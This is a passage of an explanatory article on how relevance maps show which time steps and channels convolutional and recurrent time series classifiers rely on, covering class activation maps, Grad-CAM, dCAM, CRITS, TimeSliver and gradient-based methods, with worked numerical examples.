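# Showing which parts of a time series a convolutional or recurrent classifier relies on

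## What does it mean to show which parts of a sequence a classifier relies on?

A time series is a list of measurements in a fixed order, usually the order in which an instrument took them. Examples are the voltage of a heartbeat, the noise of an engine, and the acceleration of a wrist. Time series classification assigns a whole series one label from a fixed set, such as "normal beat" or "arrhythmia". Neural networks do this well, but a trained network outputs only probabilities for the labels and doesn't show which part of the signal determined its decision. Some methods try to show this by scoring every position in the series by its influence on the decision and drawing the scores over the signal. What such a drawing means depends on how the network gets from signal to label and on what the viewer thinks the drawing shows.

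### From a signal to a label

Each position in the series is a time step, and the value recorded there is an input sample. Many instruments record several variables in parallel. Each variable is a channel, such as one lead of an electrocardiogram (ECG), though many papers call it a "feature". A series is univariate if it has one channel and multivariate if it has more.

For each class, the last layer of the network computes one number, the class score. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

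$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. The probabilities add up to 1, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves them unchanged.

A relevance map, also called a saliency map, attribution map or heat map, scores how much each time step, or each time step in each channel, mattered to one decision. Some maps have signed scores. In the definition that *TimeSliver* (2026) adopts, a positive score means that the time step pushes the output towards the predicted class, and a negative score means that it pushes the output away from that class. A relevance map describes the decision for a single series rather than the model's behaviour in general.

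The methods are post hoc, meaning that they draw information from a model after it has been trained. Theissler, Spinnato and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for Time Series Classification*, contrast them with ante hoc methods such as decision trees, whose structure a person can follow directly. A post hoc method doesn't change the classifier's structure, but its map comes from a separate calculation, which can misdescribe how the classifier reached its label even when the label is right.

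### Convolutional classifiers

A one-dimensional convolution slides a short row of weights, called a filter or kernel, along the series. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the samples beneath them and adds up the products and a constant. Three weights of one third each produce a moving average, as Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues note in their review *Deep learning for time series classification* (2018). Weights of −1, 2 and −1 pick out peaks. On the series 0, 0, 3, 0, 0, they yield 0, −3, 6, −3, 0. A rectifier (ReLU) then sets the negative values to zero, which gives the filter's feature map, 0, 0, 6, 0, 0.

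Training adjusts a filter's weights until they help tell the classes apart. Because the filter applies the same weights at every position, it responds to its pattern wherever the pattern occurs. If the series has several channels, the filter has a row of weights for each and adds the results, so the first layer already mixes the channels.

The two standard convolutional networks for time series both come from Wang, Yan and Oates (2016), *Time Series Classification from Scratch with Deep Neural Networks*. The simpler one, the fully convolutional network, has three layers, with kernels of 8, 5 and 3 samples and 128, 256 and 128 filters. After each convolution, the network applies batch normalisation, which rescales the values and speeds up training, and then the rectifier. The filters move one step at a time, and zeros at the ends of the series keep every feature map as long as the input. The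 network has no pooling steps between layers to merge neighbouring values and shorten the sequence.

Only after the third layer does the network condense what it has. Global average pooling replaces each of the 128 feature maps by its mean over time, and a final layer weights these means to obtain the class scores:

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_k(t)$$

In this formula, $A_k(t)$ is the value of feature map $k$ at time step $t$, $T$ is the length of the series, $w_k^c$ is the weight of that feature map for class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. Class activation maps are based on swapping the two sums, so that the sum over feature maps comes first. Because the network averages each feature map over time, the class score depends on which short patterns occur in the series and how often, but not on their position or order, apart from effects at the padded ends.

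How short "short" is follows from the kernels. The receptive field is the stretch of input that can affect one value inside the network. For $d$ layers whose filters move one step at a time, Ismail Fawaz, Lucas and colleagues (2019), in *InceptionTime*, give its length as

$$1 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} (k_i - 1)$$

where $k_i$ is the kernel length in layer $i$. In the fully convolutional network, a value in the first layer depends on 8 samples. A value in the second layer depends on 5 neighbouring values of the first, whose windows overlap and together cover 12 samples. The third layer adds another 2. The sum is 1 + 7 + 4 + 2 = 14.

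The residual network stacks three blocks, each with convolutions of 8, 5 and 3 samples like the network just described. A shortcut around each block adds the block's input to its output, $y = h_3 + x$, where $h_3$ is the result of the third convolution. The error signal can travel back along the shortcuts without passing through the filters, which makes a deep network easier to train. Global average pooling and the softmax follow, as before. Each block extends the receptive field by 13 samples, so the total is 1 + 3 × 13 = 40 samples. The shortcuts do not widen it because they add each input value to the output at the same position.

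At 100 measurements a second, a window of 14 samples lasts about 0.14 seconds and one of 40 samples lasts 0.4 seconds. By the same formula, the six-module network in *InceptionTime*, with kernels of up to 40 samples, has a much wider window of 235 samples. Window size matters for a relevance map because a high value in the last feature map corresponds to all 14 or 40 samples in the window, and a further step is needed to determine which of them were relevant.

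### Recurrent classifiers

A recurrent network takes in the series one time step after another and carries a summary forward. The type that matters most here is the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. It maintains two vectors: the cell state $c_t$, which serves as its memory, and the hidden state $h_t$, the portion of the memory that it passes on at time step $t$. Three gates control the traffic. Each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network calculates from the current input $x_t$ and the previous hidden state $h_{t-1}$. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the whole update as follows:

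$$i_t = \sigma(W_{xi} x_t + W_{hi} h_{t-1} + b_i)$$

$$f_t = \sigma(W_{xf} x_t + W_{hf} h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_{xo} x_t + W_{ho} h_{t-1} + b_o)$$

$$\tilde{c}_t = \tanh(W_{x\tilde{c}} x_t + W_{h\tilde{c}} h_{t-1} + b_{\tilde{c}})$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t$$

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The $W$ are weight matrices and the $b$ are constants, all learned in training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh maps it into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is new content that may be added to the memory. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory stays. The cell keeps its content almost unchanged when $f_t$ is near 1 and $i_t$ is near 0, and loses its old content when $f_t$ is near 0. The output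 gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state.

A final layer computes the class scores from the last hidden state, $S = W_S h_T + b_S$, and the softmax converts them to probabilities. Information from an early sample must therefore pass through every later hidden state to affect the label. In the fully convolutional network, however, all stretches of the signal have equally short paths to the class score because the average gives them equal weight.

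In a 2018 review, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues found that recurrent networks were rarely used for time series classification, and they gave three reasons. The networks are better suited to producing an output at every time step than one label for the whole series. They are hard to train on long series because the error signal shrinks as it passes back through the time steps. They are also slow because the time steps are not processed in parallel.

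### The UCR archive

Most comparisons of time series classifiers use the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled univariate datasets. Wang, Yan and Oates tested on 44 of them, and their fully convolutional network had or tied for the lowest error on 18. The archive has since grown to 128 datasets, and the companion UEA archive has 30 multivariate ones.

*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (Swelam, Küken and colleagues, 2026) traces all 128 datasets in the archive to their origins. In 49 of them, the values run along a spectrum or around the outline of a shape rather than over time. In 52, the labels don't correspond to a real prediction problem. The dataset PigAirwayPressure, for example, comes from an experiment on whether airway pressure can reveal internal bleeding, but its labels identify which of 52 pigs produced each trace. A correct relevance map for a classifier trained on these labels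 would mark whatever distinguishes one pig from another, so a physician who read it as a map of bleeding would be wrong even though the map was correct.

Swelam and colleagues also cite an experiment in which other researchers shuffled the time steps of every series in the same way. Accuracy hardly changed on roughly a third of the 112 datasets whose series have equal length. A classifier can evidently solve those tasks from the values at fixed positions, without using any temporal shape. Those datasets are therefore weaker tests of whether a map can find a pattern whose position varies from series to series.

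### The data, the model and the expert

A viewer may take a highlighted stretch to show where the data carry information about the class, which time steps the model's output depends on, or where an expert would look. These can be different parts of the series, even in a very simple case.

Suppose a faulty engine gives off the same brief pulse twice in a recording of 200 time steps, near steps 40 and 150, and a healthy engine gives off none. Both pulses are informative because either is enough to identify the fault, though once one is known the other adds nothing. This is a property of the data and doesn't depend on any classifier.

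Models that label every recording correctly can still depend on different parts of it. A fully convolutional network adds up evidence from both pulses. Suppose the score for "faulty" minus the score for "healthy" is −2 when there is no pulse, and each pulse adds 5. With both pulses the difference is 8, and the softmax gives "faulty" a probability of 0.9997. With one pulse the difference is 3 and the probability is still 0.95. With none the probability drops to 0.12. Each pulse supplies half of the evidence in the class scores, but removing either one lowers the probability by only about 0.05. This is a good reason to explain scores rather than probabilities.

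An LSTM whose forget gate clears the memory halfway through gets every label right from the second pulse alone, so a map of what it uses should show nothing at step 40. Another LSTM might store the first pulse in its input and then keep its input gate shut. Erasing either pulse alone leaves its label unchanged, because without the pulse at step 40 it stores the one at step 150 instead. The label changes only if both pulses are erased. A single row of scores can't express this either-or rule well.

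*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out that heat maps rest on the assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. The two pulses contribute independently in the example's convolutional network, where their effects simply add up, but not in the LSTM that stops at the first pulse.

The mechanic may attend to something else, perhaps the interval between the pulses. The fully convolutional network cannot measure that interval because it is far longer than the network's 14-sample window. A map that highlighted the gap would therefore misrepresent what the network relies on, even if it matched what the mechanic looks at.

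All of these models classify the recordings described perfectly, so accuracy cannot show which one we have. The methods themselves also do not always separate properties of the model from properties of the data. A method that removes part of a signal must replace it with something, and *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of replacement changes what the scores mean. If the replacement ignores the rest of the signal, the scores isolate what the model uses. If the replacement is a likely continuation of the rest, the scores also give credit for information that different parts of the signal share. In the engine example, a method that uses likely continuations might remove one pulse and then recreate it from the other.

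A map is faithful if it shows what the model uses, and plausible if it matches what a person would expect to matter. Jacovi and Goldberg, who write about language models, consider it dangerous to confuse the two. Their example is a judge who sees a computer's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the forecast was made. They also argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, since a person who already understood the model would not need one. Expert approval therefore measures plausibility, and tests of faithfulness have to be run on the model, for example by altering the input and recording how the output changes. Because every explanation simplifies, they argue for assessing how faithful a method is for a given model and task, rather than labeling it faithful or unfaithful.

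### From photographs to signals

The main methods come from image recognition. Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, found that all the post hoc methods they surveyed for convolutional time series classifiers originated in that field. The methods transfer easily because a time series is like an image with one dimension instead of two, and with time steps in place of pixels. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, treated each ECG recording as a one-dimensional image with a single channel, scaled the values to lie between 0 and 1, and applied two image methods to it.

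The calculation used for images can also be applied to time series, but the result is harder for a viewer to check. If a network labels a photograph "rooster" and the map marks the comb, anyone can see that this makes sense. Theissler and colleagues use this example to show that time series lack such an obvious meaning. A bump in a sensor trace means nothing to a person without knowledge of the field, and even a cardiologist does not read an ECG sample by sample. Menadjiev and colleagues show a heartbeat in which two samples have the same height but belong to different waves, with different medical meanings. A high score for "sample 137" therefore marks a position in the signal without identifying the feature there.

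Attribution scores are harder to display on a line plot than on a photograph, where a half-transparent colour can lie directly over the pixel it refers to. In *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*, Schlegel and Keim (2021) compare the usual alternatives: colouring the line itself, which can make parts of it hard to see; placing coloured bands behind it, which can overwhelm a thin curve; or plotting the scores separately, which makes them harder to match to the signal. They also note that high scores often occur right next to scores near zero. This pattern puzzles even experts, because they expect a model to have learned shapes rather than isolated instants.

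Jeyakumar and colleagues asked lay participants to choose between two explanations of an ECG label. Participants chose similar examples from the training data in 84.8 per cent of the comparisons that included them. This measured preference, not faithfulness. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested understanding more directly. They simulated both the series and the classifier, so they knew exactly which stretch decided each label, and showed 200 participants heat maps that overlapped with that stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Participants then had to predict the classifier's decisions. They did worse at 70 and 55 per cent than with fully correct maps, while the comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Even with fully correct maps, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong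 pattern when asked what the classifier had used.

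## How are the features of a convolutional network traced back to the input?

A convolutional classifier computes its class scores from feature maps, so tracing a decision back to the signal takes two steps. The first is to find which positions in the last feature maps produced the class score, and the second is to find which samples produced the values at those positions. In a network with global average pooling, the first step can be done exactly with simple arithmetic. The second step is harder, and some widely used methods skip it.

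### The class activation map

With global average pooling, a feature map has the same weight at every time step, so the sums over time and over feature maps in the class score can change places:

$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} M_c(t), \qquad M_c(t) = \sum_k w_k^c \, A_k(t)$$

The values $M_c(t)$ form the class activation map for class $c$. The method comes from image recognition, and Wang and colleagues adapted it to time series. Position $t$ contributes $M_c(t)/T$ to the class score, and these contributions plus the constant $b_c$ add up exactly to the score.

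This example uses a network with two feature maps, five positions and two classes, and omits the constants. Class A has the weights 1 and −0.5 for the two feature maps, and class B has −0.5 and 1.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature map 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Feature map 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Class activation map for A | 0 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 |
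| Class activation map for B | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |
| B minus A | 0 | −3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 |

Dividing the sums by five, the number of positions, gives class scores of 0.2 and 0.5, so the network predicts B with a probability of 0.57. Position 5 raised B's score the most, while positions 2 and 3 lowered it.

These shares are exact, but they belong to positions in the last layer, each of which summarises a whole receptive field. For example, a filter with the weights −1, 0 and 1 subtracts the previous sample from the next one and ignores the sample in the middle. After the rectifier, the series 0, 0, 0, 3, 3 gives the feature map 0, 0, 3, 3, 0. The class activation map then marks time steps 3 and 4, although the nonzero values come from the samples at steps 4 and 5. Standard networks have longer windows, so the marked position can lie further from the samples responsible.

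A second difficulty is that two networks can give the same probabilities but different maps, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Suppose another network has the same filters, but its weight for feature map 1 is higher by 1 in both classes. Class A then has the weights 2 and −0.5, and class B has 0.5 and 1. For any series, both scores rise by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change. But the map for B is now 0, 1, 0.5, 1, 3. Positions 2 and 3 now count in favour of B, although they counted against it in the original network. The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it is the same for both sets of weights.

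Subtracting one class map from the other removes this ambiguity because the part they share cancels. B minus A is 0, −3, −1.5, 1.5, 4.5 in both networks, so the difference is safer to read than either map alone. With more than two classes, you can subtract the map of the runner-up or the average of all the class maps.

### What the maps marked on known datasets

Wang and colleagues drew class activation maps for their fully convolutional network on two UCR datasets. The network correctly classified every test series in CBF, an artificial dataset with three shapes. For one class, the map was highest where the signal drops sharply. For another, it marked a sharp rise followed by a gradual decline, and for the third, a long plateau in the middle. The maps for StarLightCurves were less distinct. Two of its classes have very similar shapes. The map for one was nearly uniform, and the map for the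 other put less weight on the smooth decline.

It is easy to read too much into such a picture, as the plateau in CBF shows. A plateau longer than 14 samples does not fit into one window, so the network processes it in many overlapping windows rather than as a single shape. The plateau's length affects the score only through the number of windows the network responds to.

In their 2018 review, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues compared the maps of the fully convolutional and residual networks, starting with the GunPoint dataset. Each series in it tracks the horizontal position of an actor's right hand as the actor either draws and aims a replica gun or only points a finger. Both networks were almost 100 per cent accurate, and both maps were near zero where the curve is flat and high where it is steep, which is where the hand moves quickly. Earlier work with shapelets, short stretches of signal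 whose presence indicates a class, had singled out the lowering of the arm at around time step 120. The networks' maps marked that movement in some of the series and also marked the raising of the arm. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison cannot show which classifier found the most informative stretches, since all the classifiers were about equally accurate.

The Meat dataset contains infrared spectra of chicken, pork and turkey, so its "time steps" are positions in a spectrum. The residual network reached 97 per cent accuracy and the fully convolutional network 83 per cent. The residual network's maps had sharper contrasts. The fully convolutional network's maps for pork and turkey both highlighted a bump near the right-hand end, although the spectra of both meats have that bump. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues concluded that the residual network is better at filtering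 out uninformative regions, and attributed this to its shortcut connections.

The maps need a more cautious reading because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between class scores. A highlight that appears equally in the maps for pork and turkey cancels in the difference between their scores, so it may have had no effect on the choice between them. It could still have helped to separate both from chicken. Single-class maps cannot distinguish these cases, and the maps alone cannot show that the shortcuts caused the difference.

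### Grad-CAM and stretched maps

A class activation map requires global average pooling directly before the final layer. Only two of the nine deep networks in the 2018 review had it. Gradient-weighted class activation mapping, or Grad-CAM, extends the idea to networks with other layers after the convolutions. Since such a network has no single weight per feature map and class, Grad-CAM calculates a substitute from gradients:

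$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_k(t)}, \qquad G_c(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c \, A_k(t)\Big)$$

Here $T$ is the length of the feature map. The gradient $\partial S_c / \partial A_k(t)$ is the rate at which the class score changes as the value of feature map $k$ at position $t$ increases. Averaging it over time gives one weight per feature map. The rectifier sets negative totals to zero, so the resulting map shows only evidence in favour of the class.

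In a network with global average pooling, the gradient is $w_k^c/T$ at every position. Grad-CAM therefore gives the class activation map divided by $T$, with negative values set to zero. For class B in the worked example, it gives 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.6, so the evidence against B at positions 2 and 3 disappears.

In other networks, averaging the gradients over positions can make Grad-CAM misleading. Suppose a feature map has two positions, and the last layer gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1. If the feature map's values are 3 and 0, the class score is 3, all from the first position. But the gradients, 1 and −1, average to zero, so the Grad-CAM map is blank. Grad-CAM therefore doesn't generally give each position's exact share of the class score, as the class activation map does.

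Many networks also shorten their feature maps, through pooling between layers or through filters that move several steps at a time. Halving the length three times turns 200 time steps into 25 positions. Drawing the map over the signal requires stretching it back to 200 steps, usually by interpolation. If two neighbouring positions, eight samples apart, have the values 0 and 4, the seven samples between them receive 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 3.5, scores the network never computed. *CRITS* (Kuratomi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the result as a loss of sharpness, because shortening discards detail and stretching introduces artefacts.

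One way to avoid the blur from interpolation is to keep the feature maps as long as the input. *XCM* (Fauvel, Lin and colleagues, 2020) does this in a network for multivariate series by padding the convolutions with zeros. On an artificial dataset, Grad-CAM marked the decisive regions more precisely in this network than in MTEX-CNN, an earlier design whose maps must be stretched to the input's length. Even with padding, each value in a map still summarises a window of the input, and near the ends of the series that window includes the added zeros.

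### Which channel mattered?

A class activation map has one value per time step, even if the series has dozens of channels. The first convolutional layer mixes the channels, so the later feature maps don't show how much each one contributed. A map for a badminton stroke can mark the moment of the smash, but it can't show which sensors the classifier relied on.

One solution is to run the filters along each channel separately, so that the feature maps keep one row per channel. Boniol, Meftah and colleagues (2022), in *dCAM*, tried this and found that a filter covering only one channel cannot detect a pattern that depends on two, such as two sensors peaking at the same moment. The XCM network of Fauvel and colleagues has one branch that keeps a separate row for each channel and a parallel branch that mixes the channels, and it joins the two before the final layers.

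dCAM keeps filters that cover all channels and reorders the channels to find the relevant one. With three channels, the network receives a block of three rows, with the channels in the orders 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, so no channel has the same place in two rows. Each filter covers one whole row at a time, so it can compare channels, and the class activation map has a value for every row and time step.

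A high value in the row 2-3-1 doesn't mean that channel 2 mattered, only that the filters responded strongly to this arrangement. To find the channel responsible, Boniol and colleagues shuffle the channels at random, 100 times in their experiments, and pass each arrangement through the trained network. For each channel $d$ and each place $p$ in the row, they record the average map value $\bar{M}^{d,p}(t)$. The filters have different weights for each place. Moving a channel that matters therefore changes the values, while moving an irrelevant one leaves them roughly constant. The final score is

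$$\mathrm{dCAM}_d(t) = \mathrm{Var}_p\big[\bar{M}^{d,p}(t)\big] \cdot \mu(t)$$

where $\mu(t)$ is proportional to the average over all channels and places. The factor $\mu(t)$ picks out the time steps, and the variance picks out the channels. If at some time step one channel has the averages 1, 1, 1 in the three places and another has 0, 3, 0, their variances are 0 and 2. Both have a mean of 1, and this is no accident. Every row contains every channel, so the mean over places is the same for all of them and cannot tell them apart.

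For their tests, Boniol and colleagues inserted known patterns into series from the UCR archive. In one task, the patterns occur in two random channels of one class only, so a classifier can judge each channel by itself. In the other, both classes contain the patterns, but only one class has them in two channels at the same time. The table shows the results for residual networks on series built from StarLightCurves. Each map is scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if the map ranks every inserted sample above all the others.

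| Task | Channels | Ordinary map | Separate channels | dCAM | Random scores | Accuracy of the dCAM network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels can be judged separately | 10 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Channels can be judged separately | 100 | 0.003 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.002 | 0.97 |
| Channels must be compared | 10 | 0.026 | 0.025 | 0.43 | 0.021 | 1.00 |
| Channels must be compared | 40 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.58 |
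| Channels must be compared | 100 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.56 |

Separate filters produce far better maps than dCAM when single channels suffice, but they do no better than chance when channels must be compared. dCAM works in that second case, but only with a moderate number of channels. It stops working at 40 or 100 channels because the network itself is barely more accurate than chance (last column), so it has learned little that a map could show. A simpler convolutional network with the same rearranged input was still 88 per cent accurate with 40 channels, and its dCAM map scored 0.20.

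On real data nobody knows the correct map, but the map is probably poor if the network misclassifies many of the shuffled arrangements. It may still be wrong even if the network classifies most of them correctly.

The method cannot explain an existing convolutional classifier because the network has to be trained on the rearranged input. A residual network trained this way averaged 79.3 per cent accuracy over 23 UEA datasets, against 76.6 per cent for the ordinary version. InceptionTime was about one point less accurate than its ordinary version. The input block grows with the square of the number of channels, so computing the map takes a lot of processing when there are many channels.

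Boniol and colleagues also applied dCAM to 39 recordings, with 76 channels, of surgeons stitching with a robot. The network identified novices without error. An earlier study had used a class activation map to mark the moment when a novice pulls the suture with the left hand. dCAM marked the same gesture and attributed it mainly to the angle of the left gripper. This detail would be useful to a trainer if it is right, but there was no known answer to check it against, and the study did not test whether such feedback helped surgeons improve.

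### From a filter back to the signal

Grad-CAM and dCAM do not show which samples inside a window produced a high value, so finding them requires looking at the filters. The simplest way is to pass all the training series through the network, note where a filter's feature map reaches its highest values, and cut out the window of signal that produced each one. If these windows look alike when overlaid, their common shape is a fair description of what the filter detects.

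The weights of a first-layer filter show which input pattern it responds to most strongly. Among all stretches with the same sum of squares, the one proportional to the weights produces the highest response. For example, the filter −1, 2, −1 produces a response of 6 to the stretch −1, 2, −1, but only 4.9 to a single spike of height √6, which has the same sum of squares. This connects filters with shapelets, and Ismail Fawaz and colleagues cite a proof that learned filters are a general form of shapelets.

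Deeper filters have no such template because their weights apply to feature maps that have already passed through rectifiers. Wang and colleagues turned the filters of networks trained on the Adiac dataset into images and found that deeper filters resembled those in the preceding layers. But similar weights in different layers do not imply similar patterns in the signal, so interpreting deeper filters still requires searching for examples.

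The stretches that activate a filter most strongly show how it behaves over a whole dataset, but they don't explain a particular decision. A filter may respond strongly to a series without affecting the label, for instance if the filter's weight is the same for every class.

For a single decision, deconvolution takes a value in a feature map and matches the filter's weights to the samples that produced it. On the series 0, 1, 3, 1, 0, the filter −1, 2, −1 gives a positive value only at position 3, where it gives 4. Multiplying each weight by its sample shows that the middle sample contributed 6 and each neighbour contributed −1. A class activation map would assign all 4 to position 3.

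The same calculation can work through several layers. On a given input, each rectifier either passes its value on unchanged or outputs zero. Without the units that output zero, only multiplications and additions remain, and these combine into one weight per sample. The weights are exact for that input, but a different input may activate different units and produce different weights.

### Networks built to be traced

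CRITS, the network of Kuratomi and colleagues, has a structure that keeps this calculation short. It has one convolutional layer, followed by global max pooling, which keeps only the highest value of each feature map, and then several fully connected layers with rectifiers. Collapsing the fully connected layers gives one weight for each filter's maximum. The method then lays the filter's own weights over the stretch where the maximum occurred, multiplies them by that weight, and adds up the results for all filters:

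$$z = \sum_{t,j} w_{t,j} \, x_{t,j} + b$$

Here $z$ is the output before the final conversion to a probability, $x_{t,j}$ is the sample at time step $t$ in channel $j$, and $b$ combines the constants. The relevance of a sample is $w_{t,j}x_{t,j}$. The resulting relevance map covers both time steps and channels and requires no gradients or stretching. A sample of zero gets no relevance, however large its weight.

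Kuratomi and colleagues compared CRITS on six datasets with ROCKET, a highly accurate classifier that uses random filters. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. CRITS was slightly better on two datasets (0.88 against 0.85 at best), slightly worse on three (0.62 against 0.66 at worst), and equal on one. The comparison probably favors CRITS a little, because they tried 500 random configurations of it and used the test data to pick the best.

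They also altered the samples that each map ranked as relevant and measured how much the output changed. When they replaced the samples with zeros or inverted them, CRITS's own maps caused the largest change on four of the six datasets, ahead of three post hoc methods applied to the same network. When they replaced stretches of samples with their mean, CRITS's maps caused the smallest change on three datasets.

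Weights that are exact for the original recording do not necessarily predict how the output changes when part of it is erased. In the earlier example of an engine that gives off two identical pulses, max pooling keeps only one of the two equal maxima, so all the relevance goes to one pulse. If that pulse is erased, the other supplies the same maximum and the output stays the same.

The short path from features back to the input limits CRITS considerably. Its single convolutional layer cannot build longer patterns out of shorter ones, max pooling discards how often a pattern occurs, and the published version handles only two classes.

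The network in *TimeSliver* relies on the same swapping of sums as the class activation map. It divides the series into short overlapping segments and describes each in two ways. A convolution turns segment $k$ into a few learned numbers $Q_{kj}$. Separately, the network sorts the samples of each channel into bins by height and records the fraction $Z_{ki}$ of the segment that falls into each bin. It multiplies the two descriptions, adds up the products over all segments, and computes the class score with a linear layer:

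$$P_{ij} = \sum_k Z_{ki} Q_{kj}, \qquad S_c = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^c P_{ij} = \sum_k \Big( \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}^c Z_{ki} Q_{kj} \Big)$$

The bracket on the right is the exact share of segment $k$. The published relevance scores differ because they separate positive from negative contributions and divide each by the largest contribution that any segment makes to the same entry of $P$. *TimeSliver* proves that the scores add up to the class score, but the proof holds only without this division and only if all segments' contributions have the same sign.

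On four artificial datasets with known patterns, the scores reached areas under the precision-recall curve between 0.94 and 0.99, compared with 0.55 to 0.64 for Grad-CAM applied to a convolutional network. The two methods were applied to different networks, so the gap may not be due to the methods alone. The comparison also measures agreement with the patterns the designers inserted, and a network need not use all of them.

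The lead was much smaller on real data. The experimenters kept only the highest-ranked time steps, retrained several classifiers on them, and measured the area under the accuracy curve as they restored more of the signal. For sleep recordings, the network's own scores reached 84.0, compared with 83.2 for integrated gradients, 67.2 for Grad-CAM, and 62.7 for random scores.

The sum over segments discards their order. Where order matters, the network can add a code for position to the convolution's input. Two identical segments at different times may then receive different scores. *TimeSliver* reports using this code for three of the seven datasets in the explanation tests, after trying the network with and without it. The scores don't separate the channels, because the convolution mixes them.

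The network averaged 75.6 per cent accuracy over 26 UEA datasets, slightly above InceptionTime's 74.3 per cent. But it was less accurate than an ordinary convolutional network on two of the three real datasets in the explanation tests, scoring 72 per cent against 78 per cent on the sleep recordings and 88 per cent against 92 per cent on FordA, a dataset of engine noise.

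## How do gradient methods score each time step?

For a given input, a ReLU network computes a class score as a weighted sum of the time steps, where each weight is the gradient of the score with respect to that time step. Software can calculate gradients for recurrent networks too, so gradient methods work on any standard classifier, whereas a class activation map needs a particular last layer. Gradient methods differ in where they measure the gradient and what they multiply it by.

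### The plain gradient and gradient times input

For the sample at time step $t$ in channel $d$, the plain gradient is

$$g_{t,d} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_{t,d}}$$

Like Grad-CAM, these methods use gradients of the class score, but with respect to each input sample instead of values in a feature map. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the gradients for all samples in one backward pass. A plain gradient map shows where a tiny change in the signal would change the score most, but not how much the recorded values contributed to the score. Its entries don't add up to a meaningful total.

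Gradient times input, $x_{t,d}\,g_{t,d}$, is closer to a contribution than the gradient alone. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the difference with a forecast of capital from two investments, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$. With 100,000 in the first investment and 1,000 in the second, the products are 105,000 and 10,000, which are the exact contributions to $C$. The gradients alone, 1.05 and 10, make the second investment look far more important.

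In a network made only of weighted sums and rectifiers, the products of gradient and input add up to the class score. Real networks also add constants, which account for part of the score. Rojat and colleagues list three early studies that applied gradient times input to convolutional time series classifiers.

### When the gradient is zero

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a very small network in which the gradient fails:

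$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is therefore 0, and so is gradient times input. Yet the input is responsible for the whole output, which would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

The same thing can happen with the faulty engine that gives off two pulses. Suppose a network's score for "faulty" is $\min(1, u_1 + u_2)$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the strengths of the pulses. If both are 1, the score has already stopped rising, so both gradients are 0 and the map is blank at the two pulses, even though they are the only parts of the series that matter.

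Softmax probabilities flatten out in a similar way. With two classes, the gradient of a probability $p$ is the gradient of the score difference multiplied by $p(1-p)$. At the probability of 0.9997 in the earlier engine example, this factor is about 0.0003. It shrinks all the gradients equally, so the ranking within one map does not change, but a confident prediction gets a much fainter map than an uncertain one. Taking gradients of the class scores instead avoids this.

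SmoothGrad averages the gradients of $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat{g}_{t,d} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_{t,d}(x + \epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

A SmoothGrad score measures how sensitive the class score is, on average, near the recording. The scores do not add up to a fixed total. In the small network above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 pushes $x$ below 1 in only 2 per cent of the copies, so the score is 0.02. A standard deviation of 1 raises it to 0.16, but the copies then resemble the original less. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says that SmoothGrad makes local scores slightly less precise but the map much clearer. The original paper, *SmoothGrad* (2017), reports that the averaging also makes integrated gradients more visually coherent, though a smoother map need not be more faithful.

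### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, collects gradients along a straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the recording $x$:

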